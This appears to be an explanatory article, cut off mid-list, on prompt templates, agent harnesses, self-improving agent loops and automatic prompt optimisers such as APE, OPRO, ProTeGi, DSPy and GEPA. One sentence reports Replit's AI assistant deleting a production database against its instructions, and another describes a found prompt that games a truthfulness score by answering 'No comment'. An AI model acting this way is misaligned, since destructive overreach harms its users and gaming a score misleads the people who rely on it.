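# Hand-written and automatically generated prompt templates, and how far self-improving agents depend on them

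## Prompt templates, agents and self-improvement

A prompt template is a fixed instruction text with slots that a program fills with new data each time it uses the template. The result is a prompt, the input that a language model receives. Templates save developers from rewriting the same instructions. For example, a program that sorts ten thousand customer complaints can generate all ten thousand prompts from one template.

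Agents depend on templates more heavily than simple programs do. An agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal in several steps, for example by editing files, running commands and reacting to the output. One task can use several templates, and people write most of them. A template counts as hand-written if a person composed it, even with a model's help on the wording. Models can now write templates too, and some agents revise their own instructions based on their results. This raises the questions of whether model-generated templates are as good as hand-written ones, and whether an agent can improve itself without any hand-written template.

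### From template to prompt

*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, treats a template as a function of one or more variables. Replacing the variables with text produces a prompt. The survey's example is a template for sorting tweets, shown here with an invented tweet in place of the variable.

```
Template:  Classify the tweet as positive or negative: {TWEET}
Prompt:    Classify the tweet as positive or negative: The new tram line is open and I love it.
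```

The model receives only the second text. Nothing in it marks where the fixed words end and the tweet begins, unless the template's author adds quotation marks or labels.

Early templates often had a slot for the answer as well. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "[X] Overall, it was a [Z] movie." The program replaces [X] with a film review, the model finds the most probable word for [Z], and the program converts that word, such as "fantastic", into a label, such as "very positive". The template had to turn the task into a sentence for the model to complete. Current models follow direct instructions, so most templates now need slots only for the input.

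Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, collected 2,163 templates from open-source applications, including software from Uber and Microsoft. A language model labelled the parts of each template, and the labels had an average precision of 86% in a sample checked by humans. About 87% of the templates contained a directive (the core instruction or question), 56% gave background, 40% specified an output format and 20% included examples. The most common slot, present in 51% of templates, held the material to work on, such as a document or code.

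Commercial assistants use templates too. Anthropic starts every conversation in its Claude apps with a system prompt, a set of instructions for the model. The prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, published in Anthropic's *System prompts*, contains a slot for the current date and time.

### The texts inside an agent

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions, that training sets and that determine how the model responds to a prompt. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory and control code. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also controls what information the model receives, which tools it may call, when checks run and when the work stops. The terminology is not settled. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer the word "scaffold" in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, and *The Last Harness You'll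 Ever Build* (2026) counts even the choice of model and its settings as part of the harness.

Suppose an agent repairs bugs in a calendar program. Its task prompt, the template it follows while doing this job, might be "Repair the bug in this report, run the tests, then stop: {REPORT}". Each of its tools, such as one that runs a command and returns the output, also has a short description from which the model can work out what the tool does and how to call it.

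Coding agents usually also read context files, which are standing instructions kept in the code repository. These files typically list the commands for building and testing the software and the project's style rules. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, one open format for these files, according to its website. A large repository can hold many context files (OpenAI's main one had 88 at the time of the website's count). The file nearest to the code being edited takes precedence over the others, and anything the user types in the conversation overrides them all.

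A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads when it judges them useful. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic originally developed, an agent starts with only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches the description, the agent opens the full instructions and may then run the scripts or read further files. The calendar agent might have a skill for time zones. If the skill's one-line description is vague, the agent may never read the instructions, even if they are good. Context files and skills need no slots of their own. The harness inserts them into a larger prompt, which the model receives as one text.

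The evaluator is whatever scores the agent's work. For the calendar program, it could be a set of automatic tests that the agent cannot see. Tests cannot measure how readable a repair is, so another model might grade that, using a judge prompt with slots for the repair and the grading criteria. Editing a judge prompt changes what counts as success, so it needs more care than editing a task prompt. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support agent for users of a supercomputing centre whose editable texts include judge instructions. Staff there make the final decision on every change to the working system.

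Finally, a meta-prompt is a template that instructs a model to improve another prompt or agent. For the calendar agent it might be: "Here is the current task prompt: {PROMPT}. Here are runs that failed: {TRACES}. Find a common cause and write a better prompt." A trace records a run's messages, tool calls and results. The improver is the part of the system that follows the meta-prompt and proposes changes. It can use the same model as the agent or a different one.

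### The improvement loop

A self-improving agent changes its own prompts, code, memory or weights based on its results. Ren and colleagues count only changes that outlast the current task, so notes that an agent discards after a task do not qualify. They write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness. Improving the harness means replacing Σ while keeping θ the same, which is usually quicker than retraining the model and easier to undo.

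The loop has five steps: run, score, diagnose, change, and test again. It starts from a seed, which is the first version of the prompt, skill or agent. In the calendar example, the seed is the task prompt above, and each step gives a model different text.

| Step | What happens | Text a model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The agent attempts 20 bug reports | Task prompt with a report in its slot, tool descriptions, context file, any skill the agent opens |
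| Score | Hidden tests check each repair | None for the tests; the judge prompt if a model grades readability |
| Diagnose | The improver looks for a cause that several failures share | Meta-prompt with the task prompt and failed traces in its slots |
| Change | The improver rewrites the task prompt | The same meta-prompt, plus the diagnosis |
| Test again | The agent attempts 20 other reports under the old and new versions | Each version of the task prompt in turn, with the other texts unchanged |

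Suppose the agent repairs 12 of the first 20 bugs. In five of the eight failures, it ran the project's quick tests, which skip leap years, and stopped with the leap-year code broken. The improver adds a line to the task prompt: "Run the full test suite, because the quick one skips leap years." On the 20 other reports, the agent makes 13 repairs with the old prompt and 16 with the new one, so the harness keeps the new prompt and the loop starts again.

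In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind, in which one model with fixed weights both does the tasks and proposes the edits. The system sorts failures by what the evaluator rejected and by what the agent did to cause the rejection, because two runs can time out for different reasons. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one recurring problem. An edit is kept only if it raises the pass rate on at least one of two sets of tasks and lowers it on neither. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks, MiniMax M2.5's pass rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9% on the tasks whose traces it never saw when proposing edits. The edits led it to create required output files earlier and to stop unproductive series of tool calls.

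Such edits can't fix some failures, because the model lacks an ability that no instruction can supply. Headroom is the part of a model's failures on a task that better instructions could remove. When a task has little headroom, an improver can improve results only slightly, however good its meta-prompt.

### Measuring whether a prompt is better

Let T be a set of tasks, and let r(x, y) be the reward that the evaluator gives to output y on task x, for instance 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Write y_p(x) for the agent's output on task x under prompt p. The score of the prompt is its average reward:

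S(p; T) = (1/|T|) Σ_{x ∈ T} r(x, y_p(x))

Here |T| is the number of tasks. The calendar agent's 12 repairs out of 20 give S = 0.60. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) uses the same average and describes prompt search as finding the p that scores highest on a chosen set of tasks.

A developer wants to know the expected reward over all the tasks the agent might meet, which *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) writes as J(p). S(p; T) is only an estimate of it. If the tasks are a random sample and each is scored as a pass or a failure, the standard error of the estimate is √(S(1 − S)/|T|). For a score of 0.65 on 20 tasks, this is about 0.11, so much of the calendar agent's rise from 0.65 to 0.80 may be due to chance. Models can also give different outputs on the same task from one run to the next, which *AskALCF* cites as a reason why apparent gains from small prompt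 changes may not replicate.

Searching makes the problem worse, because an improver that tries fifty prompts and keeps the best will tend to keep one that was lucky as well as good. Researchers therefore divide their tasks into three sets. The improver learns from failures on the training tasks, scores on the validation tasks determine which version is kept, and the held-out tasks are used only to measure that version. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) follows this plan. It uses a meta-prompt containing the current prompt and the training examples that the model answered wrongly, chooses among the rewrites by validation accuracy, and reports the result on a separate test set. On 40 fresh bug reports, the calendar agent might make 25 repairs with the old prompt and 29 with the new one. That gain of 0.10 is smaller than the 0.15 on the validation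 tasks, but it is a fairer estimate of the gain to expect in later use.

Labels in published work do not always match these roles. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang and colleagues hide the traces of their "held-out" tasks from the improver but use the pass rates on those tasks to accept or reject edits, so they serve as validation tasks. All nine model-benchmark pairings improved on both sets. This consistency is partly due to the acceptance rule, which rejects any edit that lowers the pass rate on either set.

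An average can also rise without the agent solving many new tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2026) compares success on a single attempt with the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in many attempts. In one test, which used LawBench to measure how well models predict criminal charges, an optimised harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt score by 25 percentage points, putting it 16 points ahead of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in a basic harness. Over 64 attempts the gain shrank to 3 points, and the larger model led by 60% to 56%. The optimised harness had mostly made the smaller model reliable on cases it could already solve occasionally. That is a real improvement for a user who needs one good answer, and S(p; T) measures it correctly, but it matters less for an agent that learns from its first success on a previously unsolved problem.

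### Text written once and text revised against scores

A model can produce a template in two ways. In one-pass generation, it writes the text once and nobody tests how well it works, so a harmful line stays in. For example, most coding agents will draft a context file on request, according to the AGENTS.md site. In the second way, the template is optimised against scores in a loop. A model proposes versions, the system tests each on tasks, and the results guide the next version. Many of these systems also have a gate. In *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026), for example, the best new candidate replaces the old prompt only if it raises the validation score.

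*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an automated search can add to a prompt. One of the paper's systems answers questions that require facts from two documents, and the seed prompt for its second document search was a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimised prompt, produced without changing the model's weights, runs to many paragraphs. It includes a warning against merely rephrasing the original question and advice to look for the wider region when the first document covers only a small parish.

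The two methods draw on different information. A model asked to write a task prompt in one pass would very likely tell the calendar agent to run the tests, but it would have no reason to mention leap years, because that problem came to light only when repairs failed. Results for one-pass templates therefore do not apply to optimised ones, and each kind needs its own comparison with hand-written text. Hand-written templates also vary. Mao and colleagues note that developers rely heavily on trial and error, so a mature template may reflect months of feedback.

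It is harder to say whether an agent can do without hand-written text altogether, because the improver needs instructions too. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that an improver with a fixed design limits how far an agent can improve, and that the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, has this limit. Adding a second improver to revise the first leaves the same problem with the second, and so on without end. They instead put the improver inside the program it edits, so that it can rewrite its own instructions. The program still needs an initial version, and in their experiments the researchers supplied a deliberately simple one.

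## How hand-written templates shape what an agent does

A template can set the goal and the stopping point, fix the order of steps, name the tools, specify the output format, and supply procedures the model lacks. The calendar agent's one-line task prompt sets the goal of repairing a reported bug, and has the agent run the tests afterwards and then stop instead of tidying unrelated code. The later line about leap years supplies a fact the model did not have.

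Output format matters because ordinary code has to read what the model writes. If the harness looks for a command between two markers and the model puts it in a sentence, the command never runs, however good it is. Some instructions therefore look fussy to a human reader. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) tell a model to return only the body of a Python function and to indent its first line by four spaces. The body has to fit under a function signature that the user has already supplied, and Python treats indentation as part of the code.

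A model can also ignore an instruction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this. Harness code can enforce some rules more firmly, for instance by ending a run after a fixed number of steps or withholding a dangerous tool.

### ReAct: worked examples as a template

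In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built an early agent template from worked examples. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, they wrote out six solved questions as sequences of thoughts, actions and observations. The agent could take three actions: "search" fetched the start of a Wikipedia page, "lookup" found the next sentence containing a phrase, and "finish" submitted the answer and ended the run.

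One example asks for the elevation of the area that part of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient mountain-building event, extends into. It starts with a thought that sets out a plan to find the area and then its elevation. The action Search[Colorado orogeny] comes next, followed by the text that the search returned. After a few more rounds, the example ends with Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]. A model that receives six such examples and a new question continues the pattern. The harness runs each action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The examples thus show the order of steps, the tools, the format and when to stop without stating any of them as a rule.

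ReAct lets the agent choose from A ∪ L instead of only A, where A is the set of actions that affect the environment and L is the set of all possible texts. A thought is a choice from L. It changes nothing outside the agent, but the agent adds it to the context, so that c_{t+1} = (c_t, thought), and later choices depend on it.

To test whether the thoughts helped, Yao and colleagues deleted them from the same examples and ran both versions on the language model PaLM-540B. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, the model solved 71% of 134 tasks using the best prompt with thoughts and 45% using the best prompt without them. On HotpotQA, the thoughts raised the score by less than two points, and a prompt that had the model reason without searching did slightly better than ReAct.

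The ALFWorld result also depended heavily on which examples the prompt contained. The team wrote three examples for each type of task and made six prompts from them, each containing two of the three in a particular order. Success rates ranged from 48% to 71% across the six prompts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance to the close similarity between the examples and the test tasks. It found that changes as small as using synonyms in the examples could hurt performance. On this account, the template worked mainly by giving the model a procedure to copy, and alternating thought and action mattered little.

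### Reflexion: a rule for trying again

ReAct agents often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In Reflexion, Shinn and colleagues put a second loop around the agent. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a model given a third prompt explains in words what went wrong. The harness adds this explanation to the actor's prompt for the next attempt, usually keeping only the last one to three explanations. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug first and failed to use the lamp. The explanation recommended finding the lamp first, and the second attempt succeeded. Because these explanations are used only for further attempts at the same task, Reflexion does not meet Ren and colleagues' definition of self-improvement.

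People wrote the rule for when the agent gives up and reflects. In ALFWorld, the agent reflects if it repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. With this rule, it solved 130 of the 134 tasks over repeated attempts.

In the programming experiments, the agent did worse without a good stopping rule. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full Reflexion agent 68%. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests that the agent wrote for itself, its score fell to 52%. The agent could no longer tell when its program was correct, so it kept editing and broke working code. Both agent scores differ from GPT-4's by only four problems, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but a second result fits the explanation. On a set of Python problems called MBPP, Reflexion did worse than GPT-4 alone (77% against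 80%). On MBPP, 16% of the solutions that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval, a similar set where Reflexion gained 11 points.

### Sensitivity to wording and format

If a template can steer an agent, accidental features of the template might steer it too. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured this for formatting alone. They varied capitals, spacing, the separators after labels and the numbering of options, and kept the meaning and the worked examples the same. For formats p₁ to pₙ, a dataset D and an accuracy measure m, they defined the spread as

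spread = max_i m(p_i, D) − min_i m(p_i, D)

Across 53 tasks, each tested with ten random prompt formats, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The gap reached 76 points on LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

A format that suited one model often did not suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, changing the format put the other model ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time. Developers therefore have reason to retest their templates when they switch models. The Self-Harness system avoids the problem by having each model edit its own harness.

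Part of the sensitivity to templates reported in early studies came from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by which of the permitted answers it assigned the highest probability. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of rigid scoring with a model judge that assesses the meaning of an answer, using 12 templates on seven models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points under rigid scoring and half a point under the judge. The two methods agreed on mathematics problems, where the rigid scorer already recognised equivalent expressions.

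This correction applies less to agents. If an agent's harness cannot parse an answer, the answer is lost even if a more lenient judge would have accepted it, so a format error is a real failure. Stable averages can also hide changes on individual tasks. In Hua and colleagues' study, human annotators checked answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets. The answers from the 12 templates were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions, and on the rest the outcome varied with the template.

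### Newer models

Measurements from 2026 indicate that models have become much less sensitive to pure formatting but remain sensitive to wording and to errors in the input. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning. For each kind of change, they measured how much performance dropped from the clean prompt to the worst variant, averaged over six benchmarks.

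| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, extra spaces | 6.5 points | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models lose very little in the second row, which is closest to what Sclar and colleagues varied, but in the first row they do hardly better than the small open model. This weakness matters most for a template's slots, because a developer can proofread the fixed text but not what users will put into the slots. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures may overstate its sensitivity in ordinary use. But reasoning only partly solves the problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss under the most damaging word-level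 changes fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) supports the view that prompt sensitivity declines as models develop. Within a model series, larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones, and almost all models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive than the base models they came from. Adding a single worked example to the prompt also reduced sensitivity substantially. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which models trained to follow instructions still did worse on valid phrasings they had not seen in training.

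For agents, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task in its original wording and in five paraphrases, and defined robustness as

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc_0, 1)

Here Acc_0 is the accuracy with the original wording and Acc_para is the accuracy with the paraphrases. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9. Robustness differed widely between models, and the latest models were generally only modestly more robust. The same agents handled random tool failures and changes in data layout well. The paraphrases changed the user's request but not the standing instructions, so the experiment is indirect evidence about templates.

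According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the wording and order of worked examples strongly affected GPT-3, while later models may not need such examples, though phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools can still affect them.

### Context files that did not change correctness

Removing a hand-written text measures its contribution more directly than altering it and looking for damage, as sensitivity studies do. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, removed the AGENTS.md files of three Python projects. The 17 tasks came from changes the projects had already accepted, and hidden tests checked whether an agent's version was correct. Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, attempted tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 288 evaluated runs.

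Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no context file, 55.6% with the whole file in its prompt, and 55.6% when it could instead look up topics in a small wiki. Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9% in the same three conditions. None of these differences is distinguishable from chance.

Khatri examined the near misses, in which an agent's code failed only one to four hidden tests. One task required a program to renew its login token before the token expired, but the agent's code renewed it only after a request had failed. In another, the agent had worked out the relevant rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill, which a file of project conventions cannot supply. Khatri also reran two near misses 36 times in total. Codex failed every time. Claude Code solved the token task in two of three attempts without context,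 one of three with the file and none of three with the wiki.

This explanation is plausible for the files in the study, but it is based on only a handful of failures. The token case could also be explained differently, since one sentence about early renewal might have been enough. Khatri did not test files written for a particular task and leaves open whether they would help. The experiment was also small. In Khatri's simulation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

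One context file, from a project called opshin, did change how an agent worked. It warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per run without the warning, 2.4 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.7 times with the wiki. Its runs were about 24% shorter with either form of context. The comparison covers only a few tasks, and Codex showed no such saving.

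### Skills that the agent does not open

Khatri placed the context file directly in the prompt, but with skills, the agent usually sees only names and descriptions at first. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts performance on 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark with hand-written skills for each task. These skills are unusually specific. For a task about finding flood days at river stations, they name the data service to call, give the address of the flood thresholds and include code for counting the days.

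The researchers made the conditions more realistic step by step, drawing on 34,198 skills from public repositories. The pass rates were as follows.

| What the agent has | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills and an order to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, loaded if the agent chooses | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% | 33.7% |
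| Search of a collection that includes the curated skills | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Search of a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude gained 20 points from the curated skills when it had to load them, but lost most of that gain as conditions became realistic. Much of the loss came from skills it never opened. When loading was optional, Claude loaded all the curated skills in only 49% of runs, and in 31% once distracting skills were present. Search missed more of them, because even the best search method returned only about two thirds of the curated skills in its top five results.

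Loading a skill is not enough either. Kimi K2.5 loaded at least one skill in 86% of its runs, compared with 62% for Claude, which ran in a different harness. Telling Kimi to load every skill barely changed its score, which was 38.5% with the instruction and 38.9% without it. When Kimi and Qwen could search only general-purpose skills, they scored slightly lower than they did with no skills. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models, but drops of one or two points on 84 tasks are too small to establish that.

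### When a hand-written template matters

The two experiments differ mainly in what the hand-written texts contained. The SkillsBench skills contained addresses, interfaces and code that an agent would otherwise have to find or guess, while Khatri's context files contained mostly general guidance for agents that could already read the project's code. A hand-written text is most valuable when it gives a specific fact or procedure that the task requires and the agent cannot easily discover. An instruction also has to reach the model, so a crucial one is safer in the task prompt than in a skill.

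A template also helps only if the model can use it. Yao and colleagues found that the ReAct template performed worst of four prompting methods on smaller versions of PaLM, which could not learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. StarChat-beta, a weak open model, solved 26% of the HumanEval problems with or without Reflexion. If a model already solves a task every time, a better template cannot make it more correct.

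Templates therefore make the most difference on borderline tasks, which an agent solves only some of the time. Which tasks are borderline varies between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six were borderline for exactly one agent. The same context file could thus appear useful when tested with one agent and useless with another.

Output formats and stopping rules are partly an exception, because they depend on the harness as well as on the model's ability. Even a very capable model cannot infer which markers a parser requires or how long its user will wait, so someone has to specify these in the template or the surrounding code.

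## How prompt templates are generated automatically

The simplest way to get a prompt template from a model is to describe the task and ask for one. Search methods generate many templates, test them and keep the best. They differ mainly in how much information the model gets about earlier attempts, which ranges from none to a detailed record of failed runs.

### Writing a prompt in one pass

In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) observed that leading models could now write prompts competently for themselves and each other. He had been sceptical a year earlier, because prompting was so new that models were unlikely to have seen enough good examples in training. The Claude 4 and GPT-5 families had learned from more recent text, and he suspected that their developers had also deliberately trained them to write prompts. He called this a hunch, supported only by a few months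 of useful results.

Developers have a reason to train the skill, because some agents write prompts as part of their ordinary work. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent studies the user's question, plans an approach and starts several sub-agents that search in parallel. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, each sub-agent has its own tools, prompt and line of inquiry. The lead agent writes new prompts for every question and nobody tests them before they are used, so this is one-pass generation. At first, the lead agent described tasks vaguely, and sub-agents duplicated each other's work. Anthropic's developers then taught the lead agent to write detailed task descriptions.

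The lead agent still works from fixed text. *Anthropic Cookbook research agent prompts*, a guide to Anthropic's published examples, lists one fixed prompt for the lead agent, one for the sub-agents and one for an agent that handles citations. The model writes the description of the current task.

ZenML's *Building a Multi-Agent Research System for Complex Information Tasks* reports that Anthropic's multi-agent system did 90.2% better than a single agent in Anthropic's internal tests. This figure covers the whole system, including the extra agents and parallel searches, so it does not isolate the effect of the prompts. ZenML adds that Claude 4 models could diagnose a failure and suggest a better prompt when developers gave them the old prompt and examples of its errors. Search methods automate this process and test each suggestion.

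### Choosing among many candidates

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) presents the simplest way to turn one-pass generation into a search. Its method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), samples many prompts and keeps the one that works best. APE needs pairs of inputs and correct outputs but no starting prompt. To get a prompt for making nouns plural, a person might supply pairs such as "cat" and "cats". A short template containing five pairs prompts the model to write the instruction that connects them. The model generates 50 answers, which differ because of random sampling.

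APE then looks for the instruction ρ with the highest expected score:

ρ* = argmax_ρ E_{(Q,A)} [f(ρ, Q, A)]

Here Q is an input, A is its correct output, and f is 1 if the model produces A when given ρ and Q, and 0 otherwise. To save computation, APE tests every candidate on a small sample of pairs, drops the low scorers, and tests the others on more pairs until only a few remain. The model can then write variations on the best candidates, but this brought only marginal gains, so Zhou and colleagues left it out by default.

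In a test with InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, APE matched or beat the human prompt on all 24 small language tasks. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for the human prompts. APE also matched or beat the default human prompt on 17 of 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a more challenging collection.

The human-written instructions were a weak baseline. Annotators had written them for the 24 tasks and checked that they were correct, but nobody had tuned them for InstructGPT, while APE picked the best of 50 instructions by testing them on that model. A more informative comparison used an instruction that a model wrote in one pass, without search or selection. APE beat it on every task, so even in 2022 much of the benefit came from testing.

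Zhou and colleagues also used APE to improve a well-known human prompt, "Let's think step by step." The search produced a longer version, beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way", which raised InstructGPT's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.7% to 43.0%. The search depended on the human prompt, because its training data were correct solutions that InstructGPT had generated when given "Let's think step by step."

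In another experiment, APE searched for instructions for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some of the instructions it found scored high on truthfulness by making the model reply "No comment", which is never false but is useless as an answer. Whoever defines the score therefore has a large influence on the prompt, even if they don't write it.

### Showing the model past scores

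In its basic form, APE generates all its candidate prompts before testing any of them. OPRO, short for Optimization by PROmpting, uses the scores of earlier prompts to generate new ones. Its meta-prompt, described in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), lists the 20 best prompts so far with their scores. It also contains three sample problems, with a marker where the new prompt will go, and an instruction to write a prompt that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

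One such list for GSM8K includes "Let's figure it out!" with a score of 61 and "Let's solve the problem." with 63. The model proposes eight new prompts at each step, and the program scores them, updates the list and queries the model again. The model is given no explanation of why one prompt scored higher than another, so it can only use patterns in the list. Listing the prompts from worst to best gave better results than the reverse order or a random one, perhaps because the end of a meta-prompt has more influence on the output.

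For GSM8K, Yang and colleagues scored candidate prompts on 3.5% of the training problems, or about 260, using Google's PaLM 2-L to answer them. The search started with "Let's solve the problem," which scored about 60%, and reached 78.2% at the sixth step with "Let's do the math!" At step 107 it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," which scored 80.2% on the test problems, compared with 71.8% for the human-written "Let's think step by step." On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, the optimised prompts beat that human-written prompt by more than five points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with another model, text-bison.

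Two features of the comparison favour OPRO. For each pair of models on GSM8K, Yang and colleagues reported the prompt with the highest test accuracy, so their choice of prompt depended partly on the test problems. The human prompt was one general sentence, while OPRO generated a separate prompt for each of the 23 tasks.

Still, the results show why a person would struggle to find the best wording by reasoning. With PaLM 2-L, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but a sentence that combined it with "Let's think step by step" scored 49.4%, lower than either sentence alone. APE's improved prompt, which had helped InstructGPT, scored 58.8% with PaLM 2-L. OPRO users have to supply labelled problems and the meta-prompt, but the starting prompt can be empty.

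### Telling the model what went wrong

ProTeGi, the method introduced in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), adds written criticism, because a model cannot work out what to fix from a score of 61 alone. A model examines tasks that failed with the current prompt and describes the prompt's flaw. For the calendar agent, the criticism might be that the prompt does not specify which test suite to run. The model then edits the prompt to remove the flaw and paraphrases the result to produce more candidates.

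The criticism is called a "textual gradient". In ordinary training, a gradient is a set of numbers showing how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. ProTeGi computes no such numbers, so the term is an analogy.

ProTeGi uses beam search. In each round it expands every surviving prompt into many new ones and keeps the best few. It chooses these with a bandit method, which uses more of the available tests on candidates that look promising. *Introducing MAPO* (2024), which builds on ProTeGi, gives its settings as batches of 64 examples, four criticisms, four surviving prompts and six rounds. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) cites gains for ProTeGi of up to 31% over the initial prompt, on tasks such as detecting fake news. Such a gain depends heavily on how good the initial prompt was, so the figure doesn't show how ProTeGi compares with a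 skilled human writer.

Criticism is harder to use when a program calls a model several times, because the error may have started several calls before the wrong answer appeared. *TextGrad* (2024) handles such programs by passing criticism backwards. It represents a program as a graph in which arrows run from each text to the texts made from it. Suppose the program used text u to produce text v, and the system already has criticism of v. A model receives all three and writes criticism of u:

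criticism of u ← criticism of u + ∇(u, v, criticism of v)

Here ∇, which normally stands for a gradient, stands for a call to a language model. The plus sign means that TextGrad adds the new comment to a list, because u may have contributed to several later texts.

Suppose a system that answers questions using facts from two documents gives the population of a parish instead of the wider region. The first criticism is of the answer. The next might be of the search query that failed to find a document about the region, and the one after that of the prompt that produced the query. A person still has to supply the program, its first prompts and a way of judging the final output.

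### Declaring the task instead of writing the prompt

*DSPy* (2023) presents a programming framework intended to replace hand-written prompt templates in developers' code. For each model call, the developer writes a signature that names the inputs and outputs. For example, a signature might specify that a call takes a question and a summary and returns a search query. The developer then connects the calls with ordinary code. A compiler turns the signatures into prompts and revises the prompts to raise a score. In the published tests, simple DSPy programs did better than systems with hand-crafted prompts.

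DSPy still relies on some hand-written text. The names in a signature convey meaning to the model, and the framework needs its own wording to turn signatures into prompts. When Agrawal and colleagues rebuilt some DSPy programs in another framework for their GEPA experiments, they had to copy this wording to make the comparison fair.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, an optimiser for such programs that searches for instructions and worked examples together. The current version, MIPROv2, gets its examples by running the program on training tasks and saving the successful runs. A model proposes instructions for each call, based on information about the program and its data.

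The hard part is choosing a combination of instructions and examples. In its heaviest setting, MIPROv2 has 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples to choose from for each call. That gives 18 × 18 = 324 combinations for a program with one call and 324² = 104,976 for a program with two, far too many to test. MIPROv2 therefore tests a few, fits a statistical model that predicts which others will score well, and uses the predictions to choose what to test next. In experiments with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, MIPRO beat other optimisers on five of seven programs, by as much as 13% in accuracy.

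### Learning from the record of a run

MIPRO's statistical model learns only from scores, although a run also produces a lot of text. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, uses that text. It starts with a program, simple seed prompts, sets of training and validation tasks, and a limit on the number of runs. It repeats the following steps until it reaches the limit.

1. GEPA picks a version of the program from a pool, which at first contains only the seed. It also picks one of the program's prompts to change, taking them in turn.
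2. It runs that version on three training tasks and keeps the traces.
3. A feedback function returns a score for each run, along with an explanation in words.
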